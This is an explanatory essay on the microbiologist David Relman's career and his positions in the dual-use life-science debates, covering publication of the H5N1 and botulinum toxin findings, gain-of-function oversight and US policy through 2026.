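# David Relman on dual-use life science and AI-enabled biological risk

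## Relman's career and the terms of the dual-use debate

David A. Relman is an American microbiologist and infectious-disease physician at Stanford University. He became known for identifying bacteria that nobody had managed to grow in a laboratory, and later for surveying the microbes that live in and on healthy people. Since the 1990s he has also advised the US government on biological threats. This work has drawn him into three debates: whether scientists should publish findings that could help an attacker, which experiments they should do and who should decide, and how artificial intelligence changes the risk of a biological attack.

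The debate has its own vocabulary, and some of its quarrels come down to people using one word for different things.

### Dual use and its narrower relatives

Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) describes dual-use technologies as those that can serve both peaceful and offensive purposes. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper explaining why a vaccine protects poorly against one strain of a virus. A manufacturer could read the paper and make a better vaccine, but someone who wanted to start an outbreak that the vaccine wouldn't stop could also learn from it.

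By that standard most of microbiology is dual use, since almost anything people learn about how microbes cause disease might help someone cause it. Nobody could oversee that much research, so policy picks out a smaller class. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that scientists do for good ends but whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. The word "directly" limits the definition to results that someone could turn to harm more or less as they stand, which excludes a textbook chapter on how the immune system recognises viruses, since it might help an attacker only after years of further work. Many papers fall between these two cases, and whether they count as DURC depends largely on a judgment about what a capable reader could do next.

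Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Taken literally, the phrase covers much harmless and useful work, such as giving bacteria the human gene for insulin so that they produce the drug. In this debate, people use it only for experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*, in Lab Manager, cites the field's usual example, in which scientists in the United States and the Netherlands made much more contagious versions of the deadly H5N1 bird flu.

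An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is a pathogen that laboratory work has made more transmissible or more virulent, so that it might cause a pandemic. The term refers to the organism an experiment produces, whereas "gain-of-function" refers to the experiment. Many gain-of-function experiments never produce an ePPP, because the altered microbe has no realistic prospect of spreading widely among people. Research can also qualify as DURC without creating a new organism, as in the vaccine example, where the hazard lies in the information.

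The last pair of terms is biosafety, which guards against accidents with biological agents, and biosecurity, which guards against their deliberate misuse. Lab Manager also describes incidents in which staff at US government laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and Ebola. These were biosafety failures, because nobody meant any harm. The 2001 anthrax attacks were a biosecurity failure, in which someone mailed spores to American newsrooms and senators and killed five people.

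The remedies differ too. Sealed rooms and filtered air can keep a dangerous virus from leaking out of a laboratory, and withholding details from a published paper may slow down an attacker, but neither measure addresses the other risk. An ePPP raises both risks, which is probably one reason such a small group of experiments has attracted so much of the controversy.

Biosecurity also faces a problem of detection that is less severe in other fields of arms control. "Unlike nuclear weapons, it doesn't take large-scale labs," the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has written with Relman on the subject, told CISAC. Inspectors can look for a reactor or an enrichment plant, but dangerous biology can be done in a building that looks like any other research laboratory. This leaves more of the burden on scientists, their employers and the people who fund and publish their work.

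### Naming microbes that would not grow

Relman earned his medical degree at Harvard in 1982, trained in infectious diseases at Massachusetts General Hospital and moved to Stanford as a research fellow in 1986. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which runs to 2016, shows that his early papers, written before the work that made his reputation, dealt mainly with how the whooping-cough bacterium attaches to human cells.

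At that time, a doctor who wanted to know which bacterium was making a patient ill usually had to grow it. Some bacteria do not grow outside the body, including the one that causes bacillary angiomatosis, a disease in which blood vessels proliferate in the skin and other organs, mostly in people with weakened immune systems. Pathologists could see the bacteria in tissue under a microscope but could not identify them. Relman and four colleagues instead sequenced a gene directly from patients' tissue. All bacteria carry this gene in slightly different versions, and closely related bacteria have similar versions. By comparing the sequence with those from known species, they could place the unknown organism on the bacterial family tree without growing it.

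They published the result in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. Two years later, Relman and another group of colleagues did the same for Whipple's disease, a rare chronic illness that mainly affects the gut. Researchers had failed for decades to culture the bacterium that causes it. The American Society for Microbiology later named the 1990 paper one of the fifty most important in its field in the past century.

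Reading genes from a tissue sample picks up every bacterium present, including harmless ones, so a researcher needs to know which bacteria normally live there to recognise one that doesn't belong. That problem led Relman to study the human microbiome, the communities of microbes that inhabit the body. According to Stanford University's profile *David A. Relman*, papers he published in 1999 and 2005 were among the first to describe the microbes of the human mouth and gut with modern molecular methods. The 2005 paper has more than 9,400 citations, according to the Defense Science Board's *David Relman*. More recently, he has studied how stable these communities are, for instance how well they recover after a course of antibiotics.

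Relman sees a broad connection between his field and security. "There is a strong link between microbiology, infectious diseases and international security," he said when Stanford made him co-director of CISAC, in remarks that Stanford Health Policy printed in *CISAC names Stanford biosecurity expert as next co-director*. He went on to cite the destabilising effects of population growth, displacement and environmental degradation. The link he draws there concerns natural outbreaks and the conditions that breed them at least as much as weapons, and he does not present his security work as an outgrowth of his laboratory methods.

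The order of events still suggests a more practical connection. In 1994 and 1995 Relman was a consultant to the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, on genetic methods for detecting hard-to-grow pathogens and drug resistance. In 1996 he began advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on its investigation of unexplained deaths and joined his first Pentagon panel. A government worried about an unfamiliar disease, whatever its origin, has an obvious use for someone who can identify a microbe from a small tissue sample.

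### Three decades of advising the government

That first panel was the Biological Warfare Defense Review Panel of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. It reviewed the agency's work on defences against biological weapons, and Relman served on it until 2000. In 2001 he consulted for the Office of the Secretary of Defense on a review of chemical and biological technology, and in 2005 and 2006 he sat on that office's Senior Advisory Group for Biodefense.

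After the anthrax letters, Relman received many more requests for advice. In 2002 alone he sat on a National Academies panel on the biological side of counterterrorism and a National Institutes of Health panel on bioterrorism research. (The National Academies are private, congressionally chartered bodies that give the US government independent scientific advice.) From 2004 to 2006 he co-chaired the National Academies committee that wrote a report on how advances in biology might contribute to future weapons, known in the field as the Lemon-Relman report.

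In 2005 he became a founding member of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, and he served until 2014. The board cannot order a journal to withhold a paper or a laboratory to stop an experiment. Its best-known case during his time there was the H5N1 work, on which it had to advise before the papers were published.

Relman also joined the National Academies' Forum on Microbial Threats in 2005 and chaired it from 2007 to 2017. The forum brings together scientists, officials and people from industry to discuss infectious disease, and it leaves formal recommendations to other committees. In 2008 and 2009 he served on one such committee, which considered whether science still needed live smallpox virus, decades after vaccination had wiped out the disease in nature. This is a clear example of a dual-use question, because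 the stocks might help researchers develop drugs and vaccines but are also a possible source of the disease.

From 2009 to 2011 Relman was vice-chair of the National Academies committee that reviewed the science behind the FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters. The committee did not assess guilt. It concluded that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores in the letters had come from. This matters for biosecurity because the threat of punishment deters an attacker only if investigators have a decent chance of tracing an attack to its source. In 2014 and 2015 Relman served on a working group on laboratory safety that advised the director of the CDC.

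In 2019 and 2020, Relman held his best-known post outside microbiology, as chair of a National Academies committee on the unexplained symptoms that US diplomats and their families had reported in Havana and China. The committee judged directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy to be the most plausible of the mechanisms it had considered. News coverage tended to lead with that judgment, but the committee also said that each possible cause remained speculative and that readers should not treat its report as conclusive.

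### The posts he holds in 2026

By 2023 Relman was a full member of the Defense Science Board, as its biographical sheet *David Relman* (2023) records. The board mostly wrote reports for Congress and military leaders on particular defence problems, such as how to reform equipment testing, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

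He has almost certainly not been a member since the spring of 2025. On 23 April of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the service of all members of the Pentagon's advisory committees in a memorandum, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025). Hegseth did not name the committees, and he allowed his deputy to keep individual members for reasons of national security. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Defense Science Board was among those affected, according to Raw Story's *'Bold changes': Pete Hegseth ousts more top Pentagon advisors amid 'wholesale' shake-up*.

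In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then called the Department of War, went further and merged the board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board (*War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026). The department published the names of the new board's 33 members in May, and Relman's was not among them. Some biographies, including the one that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attached to *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), are out of date and still list him on the old board.

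From May 2024 to January 2025, Relman was a senior adviser in the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created to coordinate federal preparations for pandemics.

Relman still sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Its members advise the magazine on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and every year they set the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close the world is to a man-made catastrophe. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* lists the members' duties in full.

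Much of the board's reasoning concerned biology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned of possible "mirror" bacteria, synthetic cells built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life, and of new pathogens designed with the help of AI. It also cited worries about state weapons programmes, and considered the decline of US public health capacity perhaps the most immediate concern. The Clock is a committee's judgment rather than a measurement, and because the whole board signs the statement, it is only weak evidence of Relman's own priorities.

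His other current positions are at Stanford and at the veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, where he is chief of infectious diseases. He has also done work for an AI company.

### Security work at Stanford

Relman worked on biosafety at Stanford well before he held a position in security. He joined the university's Administrative Panel on Biosafety, which reviews research with hazardous biological material, in 1994 and became its chair in 2001. Most decisions about risky experiments begin in local committees like this one.

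In 2013 he became co-director of CISAC, a research centre with roots in nuclear arms control, alongside the law professor Tino Cuéllar. CISAC said at the time that both men intended to broaden its research in biosecurity and the life sciences. Over the next four years he extended the centre's scientific work into biology, engineering, medicine and the earth sciences. He and Megan Palmer, a researcher CISAC hired for the purpose, built a network of more than twenty Stanford faculty interested in biosecurity.

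He gave up the post at the end of August 2017 to lead a new Biosecurity Initiative at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, CISAC's parent body. The institute's *New biosecurity initiative launched* describes a plan for research, teaching and policy work to advance the useful applications of biology while reducing the risk of misuse. The partners came from biology, bioengineering, bioethics and law, and the medical school was a co-sponsor. Relman warned at the launch that new capabilities in the life sciences could cause large-scale harm, through malice or by accident. He thus treated biosecurity and biosafety together from the start, although many institutions handle them in separate offices.

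His Stanford work with Palmer included a report on the changing biosecurity landscape, which they wrote with Jesse Kirkpatrick and Greg Koblentz of George Mason University. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, the report drew on two years of workshops and papers and used invented scenarios to expose gaps in regulation. The current status of the initiative itself is unclear. The institute's undated profile, *David Relman*, still calls him the director of a "new" initiative, a description that must be outdated. Stanford University's more recent biography, which includes his White House post, does not mention the initiative.

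Relman has taught security mostly by lecturing in other people's courses, except for Modern Plagues, which he directed in 2001. From 2012 he lectured in Technology and National Security, a course for engineers, and in 2014 in International Security in a Changing World, for students of politics. In 2016 he added Epidemic Intelligence, on how to identify, investigate and interrupt an outbreak. Many of his students were therefore unlikely to work with pathogens but might later help write the rules for such work.

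## Whether dangerous biological findings should be published

Relman has never argued for general secrecy in biology. The committee he co-chaired in 2006 firmly supported open publication, and opponents of restriction could still use most of its arguments. But in 2012 he voted against publishing a study of H5N1 bird flu, and in 2013 he defended a journal's decision to withhold the genetic sequence of a newly reported toxin. His general principle seems to have stayed much the same, but he became more willing to act on its exceptions.

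### The 2006 report

The National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) is known as the Lemon-Relman report after the committee's co-chairs, Relman and the virologist Stanley Lemon. The committee looked five to ten years ahead. Its five main recommendations were to keep the exchange of information in the life sciences as free as possible, take a broader view of the threat, give the security agencies better scientific advice, build a shared sense of responsibility among scientists worldwide, and strengthen public health. Members compared this approach to fire prevention, which combines building codes, smoke detectors and hydrants instead of putting a fire engine on every block.

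The committee defended openness on security grounds as well as scientific ones. Defences against a new disease often draw on discoveries in unrelated fields, and nobody can predict which ones. Members cited the 2003 SARS outbreak, when researchers isolated the virus and posted its whole genome online within six weeks. Laboratories around the world could then immediately start work on tests and drugs.

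They also expected secrecy to fail. It had helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but biology is scattered across many disciplines, companies and countries, and US classification rules mainly cover work that the government does or funds. A harmful use may become apparent only long after the discovery. Trying to suppress a paper can also draw attention to it. When the Department of Health and Human Services asked a journal to hold back or alter an analysis of a possible attack on the food supply, many more people heard about the paper. The *New York Times* had already printed some of the information.

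The committee therefore reaffirmed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under this directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted unless the government classifies them, and agencies are supposed to decide on classification before awarding a grant.

Members allowed for exceptions in "relatively rare instances", when the government and scientists might need to restrict research or its publication, for example if a paper amounted to a detailed recipe for making and delivering a weapon. But they admitted that they had "labored without much success" to define such cases. They suggested looking at what the research does, such as whether it deliberately exploits a weakness in public health. They also noted that the new NSABB, of which Relman was already a member, had the job of writing specific guidelines.

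### Lists of dangerous agents

The National Academies committee did not think that any list of dangerous organisms could define the threat, though a government could try to use one to define the exceptions. Members expected a list of future threats drawn up in 2006 to last for months rather than years. RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, had risen to prominence while they were meeting. The United States already kept a list of "select agents", which laboratories may hold only under strict security rules, but it left out most of the biologically active molecules that drug researchers identify every year, and it might reassure people about whatever wasn't on it. The committee wanted officials to consider the properties that make a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and how new technology could change them.

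In 2010 Relman took the argument further with Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who also sat on the NSABB. They said a list could leave society more exposed to attack, because strict rules discourage research on vaccines and treatments for the listed organisms, and the lack of a vaccine or treatment is one of the reasons for listing an organism. As evidence they counted papers on anthrax, finding 1,049 on a component of the bacterium that scientists could study in an unlisted strain and 171 on one they could study only under the rules. The difference is suggestive, but scientists may have had other reasons to prefer the first topic, and a count from before the rules came in would have made a better test.

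Relman and Casadevall also objected that danger does not lie in the microbe alone. Smallpox would have been a much poorer weapon when nearly everyone was vaccinated, and one species name can cover both lethal strains and nearly harmless ones. The government was then considering whether to list the SARS virus, and they doubted that laboratories could share samples during a natural outbreak as quickly as they had in 2003 if it did. The CDC later listed the virus, and many scientists feared this would interfere with research, according to The Scientist's *Cranking Up Biosecurity*.

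The two wanted to keep the American list but cut it to a handful of agents that nearly everybody agrees on, exempt more of the weakened strains, and publish the reasons for each entry. Lists help police and prosecutors, who need to know exactly what the law controls, and *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* also defends this use. Judging a pathogen's properties takes expertise, and experts can disagree. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* quotes the 2006 critique in support of testing AI models for dangerous capabilities rather than for risks tied to particular pathogens.

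If lists were not enough, someone had to exercise judgment, and in 2010 Relman wanted scientists themselves to do it. In *The biological century*, a commentary for immunologists, Relman (2010) argued that people who know a field are more likely than outsiders to notice when a colleague is doing something suspicious. He thought an alert scientific community was "more effective than any piece of legislation or regulation". But he already believed, before the bird-flu dispute, that a scientist could do wrong simply by publishing. His examples of careless or irresponsible researchers included people who publish a detailed method for defeating an important medical countermeasure without an obvious beneficial purpose.

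### The H5N1 papers

In October 2011 members of the NSABB received two manuscripts from scientists who had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had submitted the other to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by the World Health Organization's count it kills about 60% of those it infects. Critics think the true rate is lower because the count misses people who never see a doctor. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

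After more than five weeks of discussion, the board advised the journals to redact both papers. The journals would publish the conclusions, but only approved scientists and health officials would see the methods and data. The board had never before recommended such a restriction, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The decision was unanimous, which means that Relman supported it. Casadevall had at first feared a slippery slope, but he concluded from the data that others could repeat the work too easily.

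The journals agreed, though *Science* wanted a written plan from the government for giving the details to every responsible scientist who asked (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). Officials never found a workable way to share the details this way. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by flu researchers, called for full publication. The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's manuscript (Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

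The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a less virulent virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, with Relman among the six opposed.

Both sides explained their reasoning in the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority did not think Fouchier's altered viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so they did not expect the paper to help anyone misuse the work in the near term. The minority thought the viruses looked as dangerous as the natural strain they came from. Relman told *Nature* that he had seen "no data that convinced me that the virulence was any less".

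They disagreed about the benefits as well. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and decide which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so officials who focused on the laboratory's mutations could miss the ones that mattered. The minority also doubted that existing surveillance could catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

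Redaction was no longer an option. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the board that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up a system of selective sharing quickly. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

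Members therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. This makes Relman's vote harder to interpret, because he had supported making the basic result public four months earlier and probably wasn't against announcing it in March. Several members, including the acting chair, Paul Keim, still thought afterwards that controlled access would have been best. All the voting members agreed on the need for a way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate use for them. Even the majority set conditions on Fouchier's paper, asking for scientific clarifications and saying that he should leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus both lethal and airborne.

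Relman also disliked how the board had reached its decision. He found the process unbalanced and had not had enough time to assess new data that had not been peer-reviewed. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher at the University of Minnesota, went further in a letter to the board and the NIH, complaining that the meeting had leaned heavily towards experts who did this kind of research and had an interest in the outcome, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The NIH official who directed the board disagreed. That June, Osterholm and Relman discussed the dispute in terms of "social contracts" and "prudence" in *Creating a mammalian-transmissible A/H5N1 influenza virus* (2012), published in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*.

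### The case for full publication

One can accept that the H5N1 papers were dangerous and still think the journals should have published them in full. The people who most needed to recognise a dangerous strain worked in the countries where H5N1 was infecting birds. In 2011, after years of negotiation, governments had agreed through the World Health Organization to share flu samples and information. In Indonesia, where the disease had ruined poultry farmers, officials took the proposal to redact the papers as a plan to withhold information. If such countries stopped sending samples, the world would lose early warning of a natural pandemic, and more people could easily die as a result than redaction would save. The majority gave this argument considerable weight.

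Publication also lets other scientists repeat the work, find mistakes and prepare defences. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others credited it with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and with prompting work on smallpox drugs (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, 2018).

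The legal argument concerns NSDD-189, which Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, read as allowing only open publication or classification, unless the government uses export controls. Classification made no sense for H5N1, because the scientists had done the work in ordinary laboratories, one of them Dutch. A rule that makes the government decide on classification at the start is somewhat fair, because otherwise the government can pay for years of work and then object to the result.

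Still, the directive limits only what the government can impose. Authors and editors can leave details out voluntarily, and the March 2012 federal policy on dual-use research expressly allowed agencies to request voluntary redaction. The H5N1 papers therefore faced a practical problem as well as a legal one, because nobody had built a system for giving the missing details to the right people.

Much of the case for openness was already in the 2006 report. Relman did not exactly contradict the report in 2012, since the committee had allowed for rare exceptions and instructions for a possible pandemic virus are a very strong candidate for one. But the committee had also argued that restrictions would generally fail and might backfire, and by 2012 Relman was willing to restrict a paper despite those problems.

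There are decent reasons to withhold the details of a dangerous finding at first. A journal can release them later but cannot take them back, or as Osterholm liked to say, "You can't unring a bell." A result may also be harmful to publish even if a capable government could rediscover it. Lewis and colleagues point out that publicising even an easily rediscovered finding may be risky if many less skilled people would like to misuse it, because it may be the step they could not manage alone. The argument for waiting is weaker when delay would cause harm, as it would during an outbreak.

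### "Inconvenient Truths" and the botulinum toxin

The next case involved botulinum toxin, which does not spread from person to person. In 2013 researchers reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found an eighth type of the toxin, which the available antitoxins did not neutralise. At the researchers' request, the journal published the findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, which it meant to keep confidential until a treatment existed.

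Relman wrote about the discovery in the same journal, in *"Inconvenient Truths" in the Pursuit of Scientific Knowledge and Public Health*, which appeared online that October and in print in 2014. People sometimes take this essay to be about H5N1. He asked whether scientists should publish a finding like this one when someone might use it to cause harm. The sequence could have helped someone make a poison that doctors could not treat, but other laboratories needed it to develop a treatment and to check the discovery.

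At the end of 2013, Relman set out what he wanted from journals in an *mBio* paper on redaction, written with Casadevall, Osterholm, the virologist Michael Imperiale and others. They cited a journal's decision to redact as an example of responsible publishing, but thought it left many questions open and called for a wider discussion to settle common standards. Imperiale had favoured publishing both H5N1 papers, whereas Osterholm and Relman had opposed publishing Fouchier's. The three could evidently agree on redaction when authors and editors chose it themselves and the withheld information was small and well defined.

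The finding did not hold up once other laboratories received strains of the bacterium. Their results contradicted the original reports on both the toxin's sequence and its resistance to treatment, and existing antitoxins neutralised it. The journal had withheld the sequence because no treatment was thought to exist, which made it harder for others to discover that one did. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. If the threat had been real, secrecy could have done more harm, since fewer research groups would have been able to work on an antitoxin. Secrecy also gives a laboratory a head start over its rivals, whatever the discoverers' motives were in this case. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary on the retests, whose author warned that it is unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial motives.

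This is the best evidence against the kind of redaction that Relman defended, but it does not show that the decision was foolish at the time. Imperiale and Casadevall conceded that redaction had delayed verification, but still considered it the responsible course given the apparent danger. The laboratories that corrected the record used shared strains, so the episode also supports controlled access, provided that independent scientists get the material quickly. The case for secrecy was probably weaker for the toxin than for the flu virus. Lewis and colleagues saw the toxin's worst case as a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and thought that the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks.

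A journal that receives such a paper has little outside help. Imperiale and Casadevall had argued for a national board to advise editors, but there was still none in 2018. Editors were also losing some control, because biologists could by then post a paper on a preprint server before any journal reviewed it.

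## Which experiments should be done, and who should decide

Relman thinks a small class of experiments needs outside review before the work starts, because by the time an editor sees a dangerous result, the experiment is over and the organism may be stored in a freezer. He also thinks a few experiments should not be done at all, and that scientists and their funders should not be the only ones deciding.

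### The 2014 pause and the debate around it

In October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected about 18 projects. The NIH planned a formal risk assessment, and that December the National Academies held a workshop to discuss what it should cover. Relman proposed six considerations, which appear in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015):

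- the properties of newly created strains, their possible consequences, and other ways of learning the same thing
- trends in science and technology over time
- how risks and benefits fall across the world, how to weigh them, and whether the result is just
- the types of possible misuse, covering both safety and security
- the moral responsibilities of scientists, and public trust
- how to assess risks and reduce them

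Relman worried about a narrow class of work, that which someone could reasonably expect to produce an agent both highly virulent and highly transmissible, in a combination not known in nature. He worried more if existing drugs and vaccines would not stop the agent. When another participant asked about transmissibility alone, Relman said that enhancing only one of these properties did not concern him. He also thought that scientists could almost always get the important knowledge by safer methods, such as disabling genes, working with altered strains or surveying what already exists in nature. He accepted that these methods might sometimes fall short.

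The second consideration is why he thought good containment was not enough. Skills and equipment were spreading, and individuals could do what had taken a large organisation ten or twenty years earlier. A result from a very safe laboratory could therefore lead to work in a much less safe one, a risk that a review limited to accidents at the original laboratory would miss.

The same month, *Nature Reviews Microbiology* published *Gain-of-function experiments* (2014), a written debate among five scientists. Relman and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, supported the pause. Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the disputed H5N1 viruses, and Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, opposed it. Michael Imperiale took a middle position. He saw a real risk of accidents but thought the government's wording was too subjective and might slow research that protects people.

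Fouchier argued that usually only gain-of-function experiments can prove that a mutation causes a trait. He said that disabling almost any gene weakens a virus, so doing it reveals little, and that computer models can find an association but rarely prove a cause. Duprex added that the benefits of basic research tend to come late and in unexpected ways, and that the flu studies had already produced findings useful for making vaccines and for surveillance.

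Relman agreed that such experiments help link genes to traits, but replied that the alternatives might be "slightly less informative, but are much less risky". He said scientists should use gain-of-function methods only for critical benefits that clearly outweigh the risks and are achievable soon. The last condition is severe because hardly any basic research can promise a benefit soon, so the rule makes very little sense outside the handful of experiments that might start a pandemic.

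The two sides also interpret the accident record differently. Lipsitch cited at least two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years of work with listed agents in American high-containment laboratories. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one infection. Fouchier answered that a worker's infection need not lead to an outbreak. He said that laboratories have several layers of protection, that his own staff were vaccinated, and that no laboratory meeting biosafety standards had caused a major epidemic in more than a century of research. Figures that a CDC official gave the National Academies workshop partly support him. They show that 1,059 reported releases between 2005 and 2012 led to ten infections and no known spread to the public.

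But most of the agents behind such figures do not pass easily between people, so the record is little help in judging the risk from a virus that does. SARS is a better comparison. Relman (2021), in *Testimony of David A. Relman, MD*, told Congress about three accidents in three countries in 2003 and 2004 that infected laboratory staff, and about a family member who died. Fouchier pointed out that those outbreaks stayed small, but a flu virus would probably be harder to contain.

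Fouchier wanted scientists and their institutions to keep the main responsibility for deciding which experiments to do, with governments overseeing and advising. Relman thought it unethical to put the public at risk and then consult only scientists. Yet Fouchier said that nobody could truly quantify the risks or the benefits, so weighing them would remain a judgment call, and Relman likewise told the workshop that even a careful analysis would involve value judgments. I think this favours Relman, since virologists know more than other people about viruses but have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should bear.

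### Taking the decision away from funders

In December 2015, Relman, Palmer and Fukuyama proposed in *Science* that a top-ranking official, such as a special assistant to the president, oversee safety and security in the life sciences with a committee's help. They also called for new research centres to study oversight itself. Fukuyama's reason, according to Lab Manager, was that the NIH has a conflict of interest because it promotes research and is also supposed to stop dangerous research. He admitted that calling for a new regulator was "a big step", because he thought there was too much regulation in general.

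Palmer traced the problem to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists wrote their own safety guidelines for genetic engineering. She considered self-governance essential, but feared that, unchecked, it would lead to a "culture of invincibility". Relman gave an example from outside flu research of what the existing system missed. Cancer researchers had altered a respiratory virus to build a better mouse model of human disease, and he thought they had made something very dangerous.

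The government moved towards Relman's position but did not go as far. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues describe the steps in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (2022). In 2016 the NSABB, which Relman had left by then, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. This was essentially the combination Relman had named. The board also found that some studies should not go ahead, because their benefits would not justify the risks. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new review system at the Department of Health and Human Services.

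Relman thought that system had serious gaps. In December 2022 he, Palmer and Lipsitch published another *Science* article with Jassi Pannu, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens* describes their recommendations.

They first asked for the dual-use rules to cover all human pathogens instead of only 15 listed agents. This follows from Relman's old objection to lists of agents. The change would also bring a lot of ordinary microbiology under the rules, so it would work only if reviewers could clear harmless projects quickly.

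Reviewers would have to carefully assess the risks of accidents, theft and diversion by insiders. Duprex argued in 2014 that existing containment was adequate, but his argument mostly concerned accidents, and physical containment does little to stop an insider.

Risky proposals would also go through an independent, government-led assessment to decide whether the work should proceed and on what conditions. Duprex's point about late and unexpected benefits is a good objection to this. Because a panel can picture an outbreak fairly easily but can't list discoveries nobody has made yet, it may reject work that would have proved useful.

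The fourth recommendation was to bring in experts from outside government. The health department used only its own experts and did not make their names public. Naming the reviewers would make it easier to spot a biased panel, though some good reviewers might then decline to serve because the field is so heated.

Finally, the rules for ePPPs would apply to every US agency and institution that funds such work. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center Faculty Contribute to Commentary Published in Science About Strengthening Oversight* (2022) describes the rules as also covering any institution that does the work.

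None of this binds laboratories in other countries. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, argue that American restrictions may even help rivals, who could advance while US research is held back. They think the research helps scientists forecast how pathogens will evolve and prepare vaccines and drugs before an outbreak. Few countries seem to be following an American example at present. Shinomiya and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

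Relman and his co-authors hoped that good US rules would inspire other countries, and Fukuyama wanted international cooperation to prevent an arms race in risky research, but these are more hopes than plans. Still, US rules reach further than the objection implies, because the US funds research abroad. The NIH, for example, funded gain-of-function research at Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. Doing a risky experiment abroad also doesn't make it any safer to do in Wisconsin. Giordano and DiEuliis themselves want strict controls, and they want scientists to show beforehand that no safer method could answer the question, which is close to what Relman asked for in 2014.

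The benefits are harder to find than the 2014 debate suggested. Shinomiya and colleagues saw no evidence that the work between 2017 and the pandemic had helped predict epidemic strains or choose vaccine strains. A little over two years is a short time to judge it by, but the COVID-19 vaccines came largely from other lines of research.

### US policy in late 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research and write a new policy. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, replacing the government's 2024 rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition of such work. Agencies were due to put it into effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,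 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. These include greater harm, easier spread and resistance to treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new federal life science funding for up to five years.

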